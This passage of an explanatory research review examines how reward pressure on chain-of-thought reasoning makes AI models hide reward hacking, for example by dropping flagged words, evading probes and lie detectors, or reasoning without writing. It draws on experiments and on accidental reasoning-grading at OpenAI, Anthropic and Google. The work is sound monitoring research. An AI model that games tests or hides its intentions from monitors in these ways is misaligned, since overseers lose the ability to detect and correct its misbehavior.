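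The polynomial task shows that a penalty on the answer can change how a model reasons, which is important in its own right, but it isn't a case of hidden misbehavior. For example, the derivative of (x − 1)²(x + 2)² is 4x³ + 6x² − 6x − 4 in expanded form, which factors into 2(x − 1)(x + 2)(2x + 1). A model can write the expanded form and then factor it, or it can apply the product rule to the original factors and never write the expanded form. Before training, Qwen-14B did not use the product rule even when the prompt contained worked examples of it. A reader pointed out, and the researchers agreed, that if the expanded form is missing from the trace, the model has presumably stopped using it, so nothing is being hidden.

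In the task with hints, the correct answer was again random and the prompt gave it away, for instance by attributing it to the user's professor. Each remedy used alone kept the hint visible in the trace but reduced the reward, and using them together reduced the reward almost to nothing. The remedies therefore failed here in practice, because an informative trace is of little use if the model no longer does its task. The conference abstract says that they achieve a "Pareto improvement" over regular training, meaning that one thing gets better and nothing gets worse. The researchers' post more precisely limits this claim to two of the three settings.

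Both remedies have drawbacks besides their effect on reward. Mind & Face keeps two sets of weights in memory, and the Face has to process the whole trace before it can begin its answer. The researchers estimate that this at most doubles the computation. In their early, unoptimized runs, training took 30% longer. A smaller Face might reduce the overhead, since its job is easier. Kokotajlo suggested that companies that already pass raw reasoning to a separate model for summarizing might need few changes to adopt the method. Reward targeting needs no second model, but the developer has to know which part of the reward belongs to which text. This is simple when the penalty is a separate term, but much harder when one judge gives a single grade for the whole response.

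A related method may partly restore monitoring after a model has learned to evade it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor that read its trace. The monitor caught only 1.4% of its hacks. They then trained the model further, rewarding traces that made its own output easier to predict and limiting how far the output for a given trace could drift. As with reward targeting, they applied the reward only to the tokens of the trace and the limit only to the tokens of the output. The monitor then caught 37.4% of hacks, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the limit, it caught 54.5% but wrongly flagged about a fifth of the attempts that were not hacks. Rewarding longer traces achieved almost nothing, so the gain did not come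 from the model simply writing more.

### Spillover on new tasks and in larger models

The study of leaked answers combined the last two kinds of spread. In half of the experiment, the penalty applied only to the summary shown to users. The models' reasoning still stopped mentioning the leak, both on the training tasks and on new ones. In one published example, a user with a burn believed in treating it with essential oils. In its reasoning, the model expressed doubt about basic first aid, and it chose the essential oils over the medically correct option. It had never trained on medical questions, and nobody had penalized its reasoning. The earlier reservations about the study apply here too, since the researchers again displayed the clearest of four runs, and they had penalized summaries more strictly than reasoning.

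All of these experiments penalized something the model could do without. Drori and colleagues say their results don't contradict the finding that models rarely obscure reasoning they need. In their experiments, the model omitted steps it didn't have to write down and gave some false descriptions of its method. The commenter from the names experiment had expected omission, because a model has finished reasoning by the time it writes its answer. It doesn't need the name there, so a penalty on the answer encourages it to drop the name instead of finding a substitute.

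Whether spillover is as strong in the largest models is unknown, because every model in these tests came from the Qwen family and had at most about 14 billion parameters. Korbak expected the effect to shrink with size and with more training in reasoning. Another reader of the early post offered a plausible explanation, that a small model may hardly distinguish its reasoning from its answer and so may not treat them differently. A model that has learned to treat them as separate kinds of text could keep a habit in one of them. That would weaken the effect of shared weights more than the effect of writing order, because the answer would still depend on the reasoning before it.

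If spillover occurs in commercial models, it could be widespread, because companies routinely train answers to be safe and pleasant. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, considers it very plausible in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that spillover has affected OpenAI's models more than the small amount of training in which graders accidentally saw the reasoning. Drori and colleagues recommend that companies test for spillover directly, by training their leading models in environments built for the purpose and by checking whether their existing safety training already causes it.

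## Why does a word stop revealing intent once it is penalized?

In most of the experiments described so far, a sign of misbehavior became less reliable after researchers put it into the reward. This happened with word lists, with language models that read for meaning, and with Zhou and Tao's monitors, which ignored wording. The explanation must therefore apply to more than vocabulary.

Before the penalty is introduced, a word such as "hack" can reveal a plan to cheat because the model has no reason to avoid it. But using the word is only a habit the model picked up from human writing, and it can skip a test without writing "hack" first. Since the penalty lowers the reward for every trace that contains the word, it discourages the plan only to the extent that the model needs the word to carry out the plan.

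### What the penalty changes

Suppose a hack always makes the tests pass and earns a reward of 1, while an honest fix succeeds with probability *p*. A keyword monitor subtracts a penalty λ whenever the trace contains "hack", which honest traces never do.

| What the agent does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Honest fix | p |
| Hack, using the word | 1 − λ |
| Hack, without the word | 1 |

With no penalty, a hack earns 1 whether or not the model uses the word, so the model has no reason to change its wording. With any penalty λ, hacking without the word earns the most on every task the model sometimes fails. A larger penalty only lowers the reward for hacking with the word. Honest work earns more than that when λ is greater than 1 − *p*, where *p* is the model's chance of solving the task honestly. If the model solves a task 60% of the time, λ must be above 0.4.

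The table assumes that rewording is free. In practice, avoiding a word may make the model lose track of its plan, so that the hack sometimes fails. If this lowers the average reward by *c*, each option falls short of the maximum by a different amount: 1 − *p* for honest work, λ for open hacking, and *c* for hacking in other words. The option with the smallest shortfall earns the most. For a task with *p* = 0.6, where honest work falls short by 0.4, the outcomes look like this:

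| Penalty λ | Cost of rewording c | What earns the most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Open hacking |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | Honest work |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | Hacking without the word |
| 5 | 0.1 | Hacking without the word |

Honest work earns more reward than hacking only if the penalty and the loss from rewording are both greater than 1 − *p*. A developer can set the penalty as high as they like but has much less control over the loss from rewording. The model loses almost nothing by using a synonym, or by leaving the plan out of the trace if the hack is simple. It should lose more when a hack needs a long written plan, at least until it has a complete substitute vocabulary. In the coin-flip task, a consistent code did not reduce accuracy, but a half-finished one could easily have done so.

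### Exploration and light penalties

Training can reinforce the best option only if the model tries it. Wong and colleagues gave each of their coding runs 400 updates of 256 attempts, or about 102,000 in all. If a model hacks without the penalized word once in 1,000 attempts, a run that size will contain about a hundred examples to reinforce. If it does so once in a million, the run has only about a 10% chance of containing at least one.

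A light penalty can reduce hacking even when hacking in unpenalized words would still earn the most reward. With a penalty of 0.2, honest work earns more reward on average than open hacking on tasks the agent solves more than 80% of the time. If hacks in other words are still rare, training moves the agent toward honest work on those tasks. The agent then hacks less often in any wording, so it has fewer chances to come across a wording that escapes the penalty.

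OpenAI's penalized agent may have gone through a phase like this early in training, when it had an advantage over rejection sampling. Baker and colleagues found that its hacking began to increase quickly about a quarter of the way through training, while hacking under rejection sampling stayed low.

Light penalties don't always help, however. In the experiments by Wong and colleagues, they did not reduce hacking at all. Their monitors judged code instead of a trace, but the incentives were similar. Passing the tests earned 3, code that compiled earned 0.5, and honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time and a penalty of 3, the average rewards are

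hack: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

The last term is the reward lost to false alarms. If the penalty is instead 1.5, which the researchers counted as light, a hack still earns more than an honest attempt (2.15 versus 1.4). By this calculation, honest work earns more only when the penalty is above about 2.4. If the monitor missed more hacks, the penalty would have to be larger.

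Making the tasks easier also reduced hacking. On problems the model could initially solve 20% of the time, all ten runs without a monitor ended in hacking. On an easier set, which it could initially solve 49% of the time, six of ten did, and doubling the length of training changed little. Hacking always earned more reward than honest work, so from the rewards alone we would expect it in every run. Presumably the other four runs reinforced enough correct solutions that the model seldom or never tried the hack.

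When nearly every attempt is already a hack, the size of the penalty may hardly matter. In a group of 16 successful hacks, 15 of which use the word, the distance from the average and the standard deviation in the advantage formula are both proportional to λ, so λ cancels out. The one hack without the word gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each of the others about −0.3, whether the penalty is 0.01 or 10. A penalty far too small to make honest work score higher than hacking can therefore still reinforce a change of wording. This effect is weaker when some attempts in the group fail, because the failures then account for most of the standard deviation. In the runs by Wong and colleagues, which scaled rewards this way, heavier penalties from a probe correlated only weakly with more evasion, at about 0.24.

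### One hundred invented attempts

The numbers below are invented. They show what a developer with a keyword monitor might see after sampling 100 attempts at each of three points in training.

| | Before the penalty | Partway through | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks that use the word | 38 | 9 | 0 |
| Hacks that don't | 2 | 13 | 30 |
| Honest attempts that use the word | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Honest attempts that don't | 56 | 77 | 70 |
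| **Attempts the monitor flags** | **42** | **10** | **0** |
| **All hacks** | **40** | **22** | **30** |

Honest attempts that use the word are false alarms, as when the model considers a hack and decides against it.

Before the penalty, the word is good evidence of a hack. Of the 42 attempts that contain it, 38 are hacks, compared with 2 of the 58 that don't. At the end of training, no attempt contains the word, so its absence can't distinguish one attempt from another. The chance that an attempt without the word is a hack has risen from 3% to 30%, which is now the overall rate of hacking.

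The penalty has done some good in this example, since hacking ends lower than it began. But between the second and third samples, hacking rises from 22 to 30 while flags fall from 10 to 0, so a developer who looked only at the flags would have no reason to stop.

The blog post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates the general point with probabilities. Suppose only 10% of the available training methods produce an aligned model (one with the goals its developers intended), and a test classifies models correctly 90% of the time. Of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. If a developer runs the test only at the end and discards every model that fails, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains models to pass, and a misaligned model needs only a small change to do so, the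 chance is probably close to the original 10%. The post describes this second figure as a judgment, because it depends on the path training takes.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that training on a measure can also make good behavior more common. Bayes' rule separates the two effects:

odds of honesty after passing = (share of honest attempts that pass ÷ share of hacks that pass) × odds of honesty before the check

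In the invented example, 56 of 60 honest attempts and 2 of 40 hacks pass the monitor before the penalty, so honest attempts pass at about 19 times the rate of hacks. The odds that an attempt is honest are 60 to 40 before the check and 28 to 1 after it. By the end of training, honest attempts and hacks pass at the same rate, and the odds are 70 to 30 both before and after the check. The penalty made the agent somewhat more honest but made the monitor useless, so an attempt that passes is less likely to be honest than it was before the penalty. It would have been more likely to be honest if training had left three or fewer hacks in every 100 attempts. This comparison ignores the 42 of every 100 attempts that the monitor discarded before the penalty, which a developer might find unacceptable.

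So the argument from proxies doesn't prove that penalizing a measure always makes things worse. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favors more openness to training on such measures, while granting that this training partly optimizes for hidden misbehavior. For a word list, though, the ratio is likely to fall far, because so many hacks can pass with only a small change in wording.

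### What kind of Goodhart failure is this?

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four different problems that people call "Goodhart's law", and any of them can affect a list of banned words.

| Kind | What goes wrong | An example with banned words |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting the best scores also selects for luck | A developer tests twenty versions of a model on a few traces each and keeps the one with the fewest flags |
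| Extremal | The measure is pushed outside the range in which it was reliable | Long training produces traces unlike any that the developer used to choose the words |
| Causal | Someone changes the measure without changing what it stood for | A developer deletes "hack" from the traces before counting it |
| Adversarial | Someone with a different goal responds to the measure | An agent earns more by cheating in other words |

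The penalty on the word "hack" best fits a type of adversarial failure called the cobra effect. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about colonial India, where the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. Baker and colleagues give a similar example from Hanoi in 1902, when the government paid for rat tails and people began farming rats.

In a cobra effect, an authority ties an incentive to a measure, and people respond by changing something else that affects the measure, which the authority had overlooked because it was constant or unobserved. Hardly anyone had a reason to breed cobras before the bounty, so the number of dead cobras was a fair sign of how many wild ones people had killed. Similarly, the number of traces containing "hack" was a fair sign of how often the model planned one, because its way of describing a hack was fairly constant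 before the penalty. The bounty led people to breed cobras, and the penalty changed the model's wording. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this is also a kind of causal failure, because it manipulates the measure directly.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and, with less confidence, that defining it in terms of agents may be a drawback when the regressional and extremal kinds have statistical definitions. The second objection matters here because a model in training, unlike a cobra breeder who knows about the bounty and wants the money, needn't know about the monitor or want anything from it. Hacks without the penalized word earn more reward than hacks with it, so each update makes them more likely, and the result could be the same in a model that had no representation of being monitored. Calling this a cobra effect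 therefore describes the incentives and isn't evidence that the model meant to deceive anyone.

Optimizing a measure too far can be merely useless for the goal, or it can be harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the first case weak Goodhart's law and the second strong. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed, especially on how often very large gaps occur. In the invented example, training past the middle sample was harmful because hacking increased. Even if hacking had stayed at 22, the developer would have lost a way to find it.

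### Would a better measure hold up?

Replacing the word list with a more accurate monitor may not help, because accuracy on existing traces is a poor guide to how a monitor will perform once it affects the reward. Wong and colleagues showed this with an artificial monitor. They gave it the correct verdict on whether each attempt was a hack, then reversed some verdicts at random, so the model could not learn to cause its mistakes. At 70% and 90% accuracy, this monitor matched or beat probes and language model judges that were at least as accurate, both at preventing hacking and at preserving the model's ability to solve problems.

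This suggests that predictable errors do more damage than frequent ones. A word list's errors are about as predictable as possible, because it misses every hack that avoids the listed words. Suppose one list catches 95% of hacks and misses the rest because they use other words, while another monitor catches 70% and misses the rest at random. Before training, the list is the better monitor. Under a penalty, however, a model can learn to produce only the hacks that the list misses. It can't do the same with the other monitor, because no type of hack reliably gets past it.

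A more capable judge may leave fewer predictable gaps. Wong and colleagues trained models against several language model judges that were about equally accurate before training. The more capable judges lost less accuracy during training. After training against GLM 5.1, the model solved 19.4% of test problems with the loophole closed, compared with 12.7% after training against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped with Qwen3 but made GLM worse.

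The researchers also checked whether another judge could detect what the first had come to miss. In three runs, the accuracy of the Qwen3 judge used in training fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in training, fell by between 30% and 34% on the same attempts. A language model kept in reserve as an independent check may therefore miss much of what the training judge misses, though the researchers note that stronger judges or better prompts might do better.

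Zhou and Tao found that monitors that ignore wording can fail too. Before using any monitor in training, they tested it on 256 attempts from an earlier run, half of them hacks. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen hack higher than a randomly chosen honest attempt. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect monitor.

| Monitor | What it measures | AUROC before training | Share of hacks at the end of each run |
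|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations | 0.78 | 95%, 96%, 97% |
| Five-point monitor | How early the model settles on its answer, at five points in the trace | 0.75 | 16%, 88%, 94% |
| Cut | The same, at one point | 0.73 | 9%, 13%, 93% |

All three passed the required score of 0.65, but that is a fairly low bar, and the uncertainty ranges for Cut and the five-point monitor extend below it. Even so, the median scores of both trace monitors ended at zero in every run, no matter how much the model hacked.

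Zhou and Tao applied the penalty in a way that made a zero score easy to reach. An attempt lost reward only if its score was above the average for its group of eight. The model could therefore always gain by settling on its answer later than in its other attempts, however low its score already was. Zhou and Tao acknowledge this, but point out that nothing in their formula required runs with the same score to behave differently.

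Those penalties may still have helped. In the three runs with the least hacking, 70% to 79% of the attempts that passed the visible test also passed the hidden ones, compared with at most 3% in the other three. The only run without a monitor ended with 98% hacks, but a single run is weak evidence for a comparison. Training also stopped at step 120, and one monitored run had started hacking as late as step 96, so others might have done so with more training. Three runs per monitor are also too few to rank the monitors. Even if one monitor had failed in every run and another in none, a standard significance test would give a *p*-value of 0.1.

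The probe failed for a different reason. The researchers had tested it on the activations at the end of the model's code. During training, the software first added a short exchange in which the model affirmed that it had answered truthfully, and applied the probe after that. The score at that position was about one billionth from the first recorded step, so the penalty was practically zero and the runs had almost no monitoring. The model hadn't learned to evade the probe, but a developer who saw only the low score could easily have taken it as a sign of complete success.

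### Penalizing activations instead of words

That accident doesn't show whether a working probe would keep working after training. It might, because a model can replace a word in its trace without changing the internal state that the probe detects. But training also changes the weights that produce the activations, so the probe could still fail.

Gupta and Jenner (2025) tested this in *RL-Obfuscation* on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, rewarding them for giving harmful answers while avoiding detection by a probe. The results depended on how the probe combined its scores across the text. After training, a probe that averaged its scores missed 82% of the largest model's harmful answers. A probe that used only the highest score missed 4%, and one that learned which parts of the text to weigh most heavily missed 2%.

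The researchers emphasize that this was a stress test: only harmful answers earned the full reward, so the models couldn't earn it honestly. The evasion they found shows that some probes are vulnerable, but not how often a model would evade them if it could earn a high reward honestly. Other probes still worked, which is encouraging, but a longer or different training run might have defeated them.

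Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, gave their models an honest option. They used a lie detector trained on activations and 65,000 pairs of answers, each with one truthful answer and one that contradicted information in the prompt. A truthful answer scored 1, an undetected lie 2, and a detected lie −1. Because the detector used the original model's activations and affected only the labels on the training data, a trained model could evade it only by writing differently.

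If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, and a model can't tell which ones, the average value of a lie is

2 × (1 − t) − 1 × t = 2 − 3t

This is less than 1 whenever *t* is above one third, so even a mediocre detector should make honesty more rewarding than lying. In the experiment, models that learned from their own attempts still lied more than 85% of the time when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies. The gap between one third and 70% roughly indicates how much a model can gain by finding the particular lies that a detector misses.

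Cundy and Gleave identify three things that favored honesty, which correspond closely to the factors in the reward table. The first was a more accurate detector, which left the model fewer lies that would escape detection. The second was less exploration. Models that learned from fixed pairs of answers, instead of their own attempts, lied less than 25% of the time with detectors of realistic accuracy. The third was a stronger penalty for drifting away from an honest starting model, which in effect penalizes rewording more. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a weak drift penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, and a strong one brought lying close to zero.

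A 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues mapped similar conditions for probes on programming tasks. According to Zhou and Tao, the outcome again depended on the combination of detector strength, drift penalty and monitor pressure. Models were honest when the penalties for drift and detection were both high enough, while hacking and evasion were common when the drift penalty was low. Zhou and Tao used a low drift penalty, so the conditions in their runs were already unfavorable to honesty.

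Wong and colleagues penalized hacks with a probe trained on other data, and the model first produced hacks that the probe had always been bad at recognizing. Its activations began to shift away from what the probe detected only after hacking had become common. They then trained a new probe on hacks from three earlier runs and used it in repeats of those runs. None of the repeats turned to hacking, and the activations did not shift. The same probe also suppressed hacking in seven new runs, which differed mainly in the order of the training problems, but the activations shifted about as much as they had with the original probe. A penalty can therefore improve a model's behavior and make the measure less reliable in the same run.

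## Has this happened in models people use?

In nearly all experiments so far, researchers deliberately applied reward pressure to the chain of thought, mostly in small models. DeepSeek also chose to reward how the chain of thought reads when it trained DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI and Anthropic both accidentally let the chain of thought affect the reward while training models they later released, even though OpenAI has a policy against grading it.

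### Graders that could see the reasoning

In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the chain of thought in some reinforcement learning runs for released models. A grader here is a language model that scores the record of an attempt, and the score counts toward the reward. When the record includes the reasoning, anything in the reasoning can raise or lower the score, even if no one intended it to.

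The error affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini, but not GPT-5.5. Redwood Research, which commented on a draft of the disclosure, says the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts in GPT-5.4 Thinking's training. That figure may refer to all of the model's reinforcement learning or only to the part in which the error occurred.

OpenAI found the error when it checked past training runs with a new automated system that looks for graded reasoning. Two months earlier, it had described an "ongoing commitment" not to put direct pressure on the reasoning of its leading models. In the same post, it promised to publish a new measurement of how well models can control their reasoning, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. That model turned out to be one of those affected, so the policy evidently did not ensure that OpenAI trained it without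 such pressure.

### How OpenAI looked for damage

OpenAI reported no clear loss of monitorability, while allowing that there could be effects that are harder to measure.

It checked whether seeing the reasoning had changed the grader's scores by comparing a grader that could see the trace with one that could not. The two agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked the trace and had slightly different prompts. As far as this comparison shows, access to the reasoning affected the scores no more than a small change in the prompt did.

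OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score through the affected stages of training. The paper that introduced the score, *Monitoring Monitorability*, defines it as the product of two rates:

score = share of true cases the monitor identifies × share of other cases it correctly clears

A monitor that identifies 90% of the cases of misbehavior and clears 95% of the rest gets a score of 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. One that flags everything gets 1 × 0 = 0. The score stayed fairly constant in the affected models. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant as a comparison and again found no effect on the score, but it didn't repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking. A constant score is evidence that the models didn't learn to obscure their reasoning, because the same evaluations can detect simple models that researchers have deliberately trained to do so.

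The remaining evidence came from experiments, not from the released models. OpenAI deliberately graded reasoning to find out how much grading a model can undergo before its traces change. None of the properties it measured, including how confident the reasoning sounded, changed with the amounts of training it tried. All but one of the experiments had more graded samples than any of the released models.

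### What Redwood Research accepted and doubted

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. It estimated that the investigation removed about 80% of the concern about deploying these models that news of the grading would otherwise have added. The tests make it unlikely that the grading had a large, general effect on the traces.

Its main doubt concerned rare statements. Suppose that in 0.1% of the attempts that the affected grader scored, the model wrote that it wanted power, and that the grader gave a worse score in those attempts and nowhere else. The share of all attempts in which the reasoning changed the score would be

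1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

or 15 in a million. (Redwood's text gives a figure ten times as large, apparently through a slip.) Over a long training run, the model could still learn not to mention such goals. OpenAI's tests would probably not have detected this. If a small change in a grader's prompt alters 3% of its verdicts, a comparison of graders can't detect an effect in 1% of cases, let alone 0.1%. The monitorability score would stay the same too, because the rest of the reasoning would be as informative as before.

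Whether so little pressure can change a model depends on how much training there was. OpenAI regards that as commercially sensitive, so Redwood had to guess. If the whole run covered ten trillion tokens, and seeing the reasoning changed the grader's verdict 1% of the time, the affected attempts would contain

10,000,000,000,000 × 1.5% × 1% = 1.5 billion tokens

That is probably more reinforcement learning than almost any published study has used to measure how quickly such training damages a trace. The figure is an upper estimate, because it assumes that the error lasted for the whole run and changed each affected verdict from the best possible score to the worst.

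Redwood also considered a grader whose scores depend only slightly on the reasoning. It assumed that the effect on the model is proportional to this dependence, so a grader whose scores depend on the reasoning one ten-thousandth as much would have the same effect over 10,000 times as many attempts. This is true of the simplest training method when each update is small. But the assumption could underestimate the effect with methods that divide by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, for the same reason that a tiny word penalty could matter in the earlier calculation with 16 successful hacks.

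None of this shows that the grading did harm. Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that it had made the models suppress signs of power-seeking or other worrying goals. Even if it had, a monitor would probably still detect a damaging action, because the model would have to reason about the action itself. But researchers trying to find out whether a model has bad goals would lose the occasional remarks that reveal them. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought the scenario of rare power-seeking statements was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

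Redwood struggled to evaluate the draft disclosure because crucial information was missing, and OpenAI responded by adding answers to Redwood's most important questions. Redwood still thought the finished post would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing its evidence selectively. It suggested that OpenAI publish the average difference between scores given with and without the reasoning, as a fraction of the overall variation in reward. It also suggested repeating the experiments with rare remarks about bad goals instead of properties such as confidence. The second suggestion seems more useful, since a model might learn to drop one kind of statement much faster than another.

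### The errors at Anthropic

Anthropic's errors affected a larger share of its training. Redwood reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought in Claude Mythos's training to the reward function. The error, which Anthropic disclosed in a risk update for that model, had gone unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

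An earlier error had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's traces, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic reported it in that model's system card (the safety documentation that accompanies a release). Redwood also describes a miscommunication about the exposure of Opus 4's reasoning. Redwood thinks Anthropic should have changed its development process after the first technical error to make another exposure impossible.

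The 8% figure is about five times OpenAI's 1.5%, but the pressure wasn't necessarily five times as strong. A reward function may receive the reasoning but give it little weight. The effect depends on how much the reasoning changed the reward, in which direction, and over how many attempts, and the share of exposed traces doesn't measure any of these.

Claude models used to have much more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's models did. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on one of OpenAI's later models, speculates that accidental training on Claude's reasoning may be the cause. But the two companies' models differ in many other ways, and OpenAI's models also had some training of this kind, so the difference is weak evidence for any one explanation.

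### A training run at Google

The strongest evidence that grading can hide misbehavior in a large company's training comes from a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the description of this run in Google's safety documentation for Gemini 4 Argon. Google went back to the existing run to estimate what training on the reasoning does, and had not set it up to test concealment.

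| | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer who counted words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, but it had apparently risen by about a quarter. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the change, although the comparison rests on one run of each kind.

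The words also declined more than the disclosures did. The reasoning mentioned 88.8% of hacks at the start of the run and 63.6% at the end, a relative fall of 28%, compared with 61% for the words. Some of this difference may come from traces that described the hack in other words, as in the experiments with word lists. But the figures alone don't establish substitution, because traces might also have mentioned hacking fewer times each, or less often in attempts that were not hacks.

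If hacks rose by 26%, as the features associated with them did, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Most of the loss would then come from additional hacks that a reader of the reasoning could not see.

Google's result makes OpenAI's and Anthropic's accidents look more worrying because it shows that the effect can occur outside an academic experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model. The open question about the released models is how much pressure the effect requires, which Google's result doesn't answer.

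### Can a model change its reasoning when asked?

Another way to assess the risk in released models is to test how well they can alter their reasoning. OpenAI published such a test, CoT-Control, in March 2026. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks combines a problem from an existing benchmark, such as a science question or a software repair, with one instruction about the reasoning. The model might have to avoid certain words relevant to the problem, write only in lowercase letters or add a given word to every sentence. A model's controllability is the share of its reasoning traces that follow the instruction.

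The 13 models in the study scored between 0.1% and 15.4%, which was reassuring. Larger models scored somewhat higher than smaller ones, though the gains diminished with size, and models complied less when they reasoned for longer. Telling a model that a monitor would read its reasoning raised its score only slightly. OpenAI also used an automated search to find prompts that improved control, but these helped little with new kinds of instructions, such as leaving out the spaces between words.

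Training might still teach a low-scoring model to avoid words, because a penalty changes how the model usually writes and an instruction does not. If someone had asked the trained coin-flip model to go back to "Heads" and "Tails", it might well have failed, and no one could have told from its low score how its reasoning came to look that way.

Training also needs only occasional successes to start from, and even a model near the bottom of OpenAI's range could produce them over a long run. A penalty that counts words also gives partial credit, because a trace that contains a banned word once gets a higher reward than one that contains it ten times, although both fail the test.

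OpenAI called the test a canary, or early warning. It said that low controllability does not guarantee high monitorability, because direct pressure on the reasoning could still damage it. The low scores also applied only to the models in the study. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released before the test existed, had very strong control of its reasoning, and that in October 2026 it still had more control than any other current model.

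### The rise in controllability

After March, OpenAI's models quickly got better at following the instructions. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the GPT-6 Astra system card, which reports that Astra complied with 60.9% of the instructions in traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. At that length, GPT-5.5 Thinking had complied with only 1.7% of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol with 16.1%.

It is important to compare traces of similar length, because one slip anywhere in the text is usually enough to fail. If a model is equally likely to slip at every point, its chance of getting through a trace of *L* tokens is roughly

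$$p(L) = p(1000)^{L/1000}$$

The figures for 1,000 tokens below are OpenAI's, for traces of about that length, and the formula gives the rest.

| Length of trace | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 tokens | 36% | 63% | 88% |
| 1,000 tokens (measured) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| 4,000 tokens | almost 0 | 0.07% | 14% |
| 10,000 tokens | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.7% |

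Slips are unlikely to be so evenly distributed, since a model that has kept a rule for several pages may have found a way of writing that makes the rule easy to keep. But the calculation shows why a model that controls short traces well can still control long ones poorly. Astra also tends to use fewer tokens than earlier models, so more of its traces are short enough for it to control well.

Similarly, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The report adds that they still have trouble doing this throughout reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of words.

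The cause of the rise is disputed. OpenAI attributes Astra's lower monitorability to greater intelligence and denies that direct pressure on the reasoning or changes in architecture caused it. *Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that greater capability explains part of the drop but considers the drop too large to be explained by that alone. It mentions that pretraining data may now include many examples of AI companies monitoring their models' reasoning. It also points out that OpenAI's March study found that reinforcement learning reduced controllability, whereas Astra's controllability increased during training.

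OpenAI's November 2026 study of what affects monitorability from pretraining onward found that reinforcement learning can raise controllability. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the tenfold decline that OpenAI reported in March, which came from one open model with 7 billion parameters, trained on mathematics. Companies train their leading models on a much wider range of tasks, some of which probably reward following detailed instructions about how to write. A model could carry that skill over to its reasoning even if nobody graded the reasoning.

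The November study also found that training on text written by other models can increase controllability. Redwood Research had already raised a related concern, that OpenAI's models sometimes learn from the outputs of earlier ones and could inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor. A reader of its review added that training a model on finished examples of reasoning might teach it that reasoning should look nice, even if the examples came from a model with informative traces. If so, a brief grading accident in one model could affect later models whose own reasoning was never penalized. Redwood thought this inheritance and spillover from rewards on the output were plausible reasons not to focus too much on direct grading.

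### Doing more without writing

Controllability matters less if a model doesn't need to write its reasoning in the first place, so the November study also measured what models can do without a chain of thought. It linked this ability to the perplexity of the base model, the model as it is before reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

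where the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

Base models with lower perplexity did better without written reasoning. A plausible explanation is that people often write a result without the steps that led to it, so a model that has to predict the result must do some of the work internally. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity and better performance without written reasoning go together, and asks all leading AI companies to publish how they are related in their own models, as OpenAI has done. If the relationship holds, ordinary progress in pretraining makes the written reasoning less informative even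 when training puts no pressure on its words.

In the UK institute's tests, 凤凰网科技 reports, GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written reasoning, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most 6 minutes for the models tested before. The times are estimates of how hard the problems are. The institute warned in the system card that Astra's result might be too high because the model could have seen some of the problems during training. Even if the true figure were about 20 minutes, it would be more than three times the earlier one.

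### What these measurements leave out

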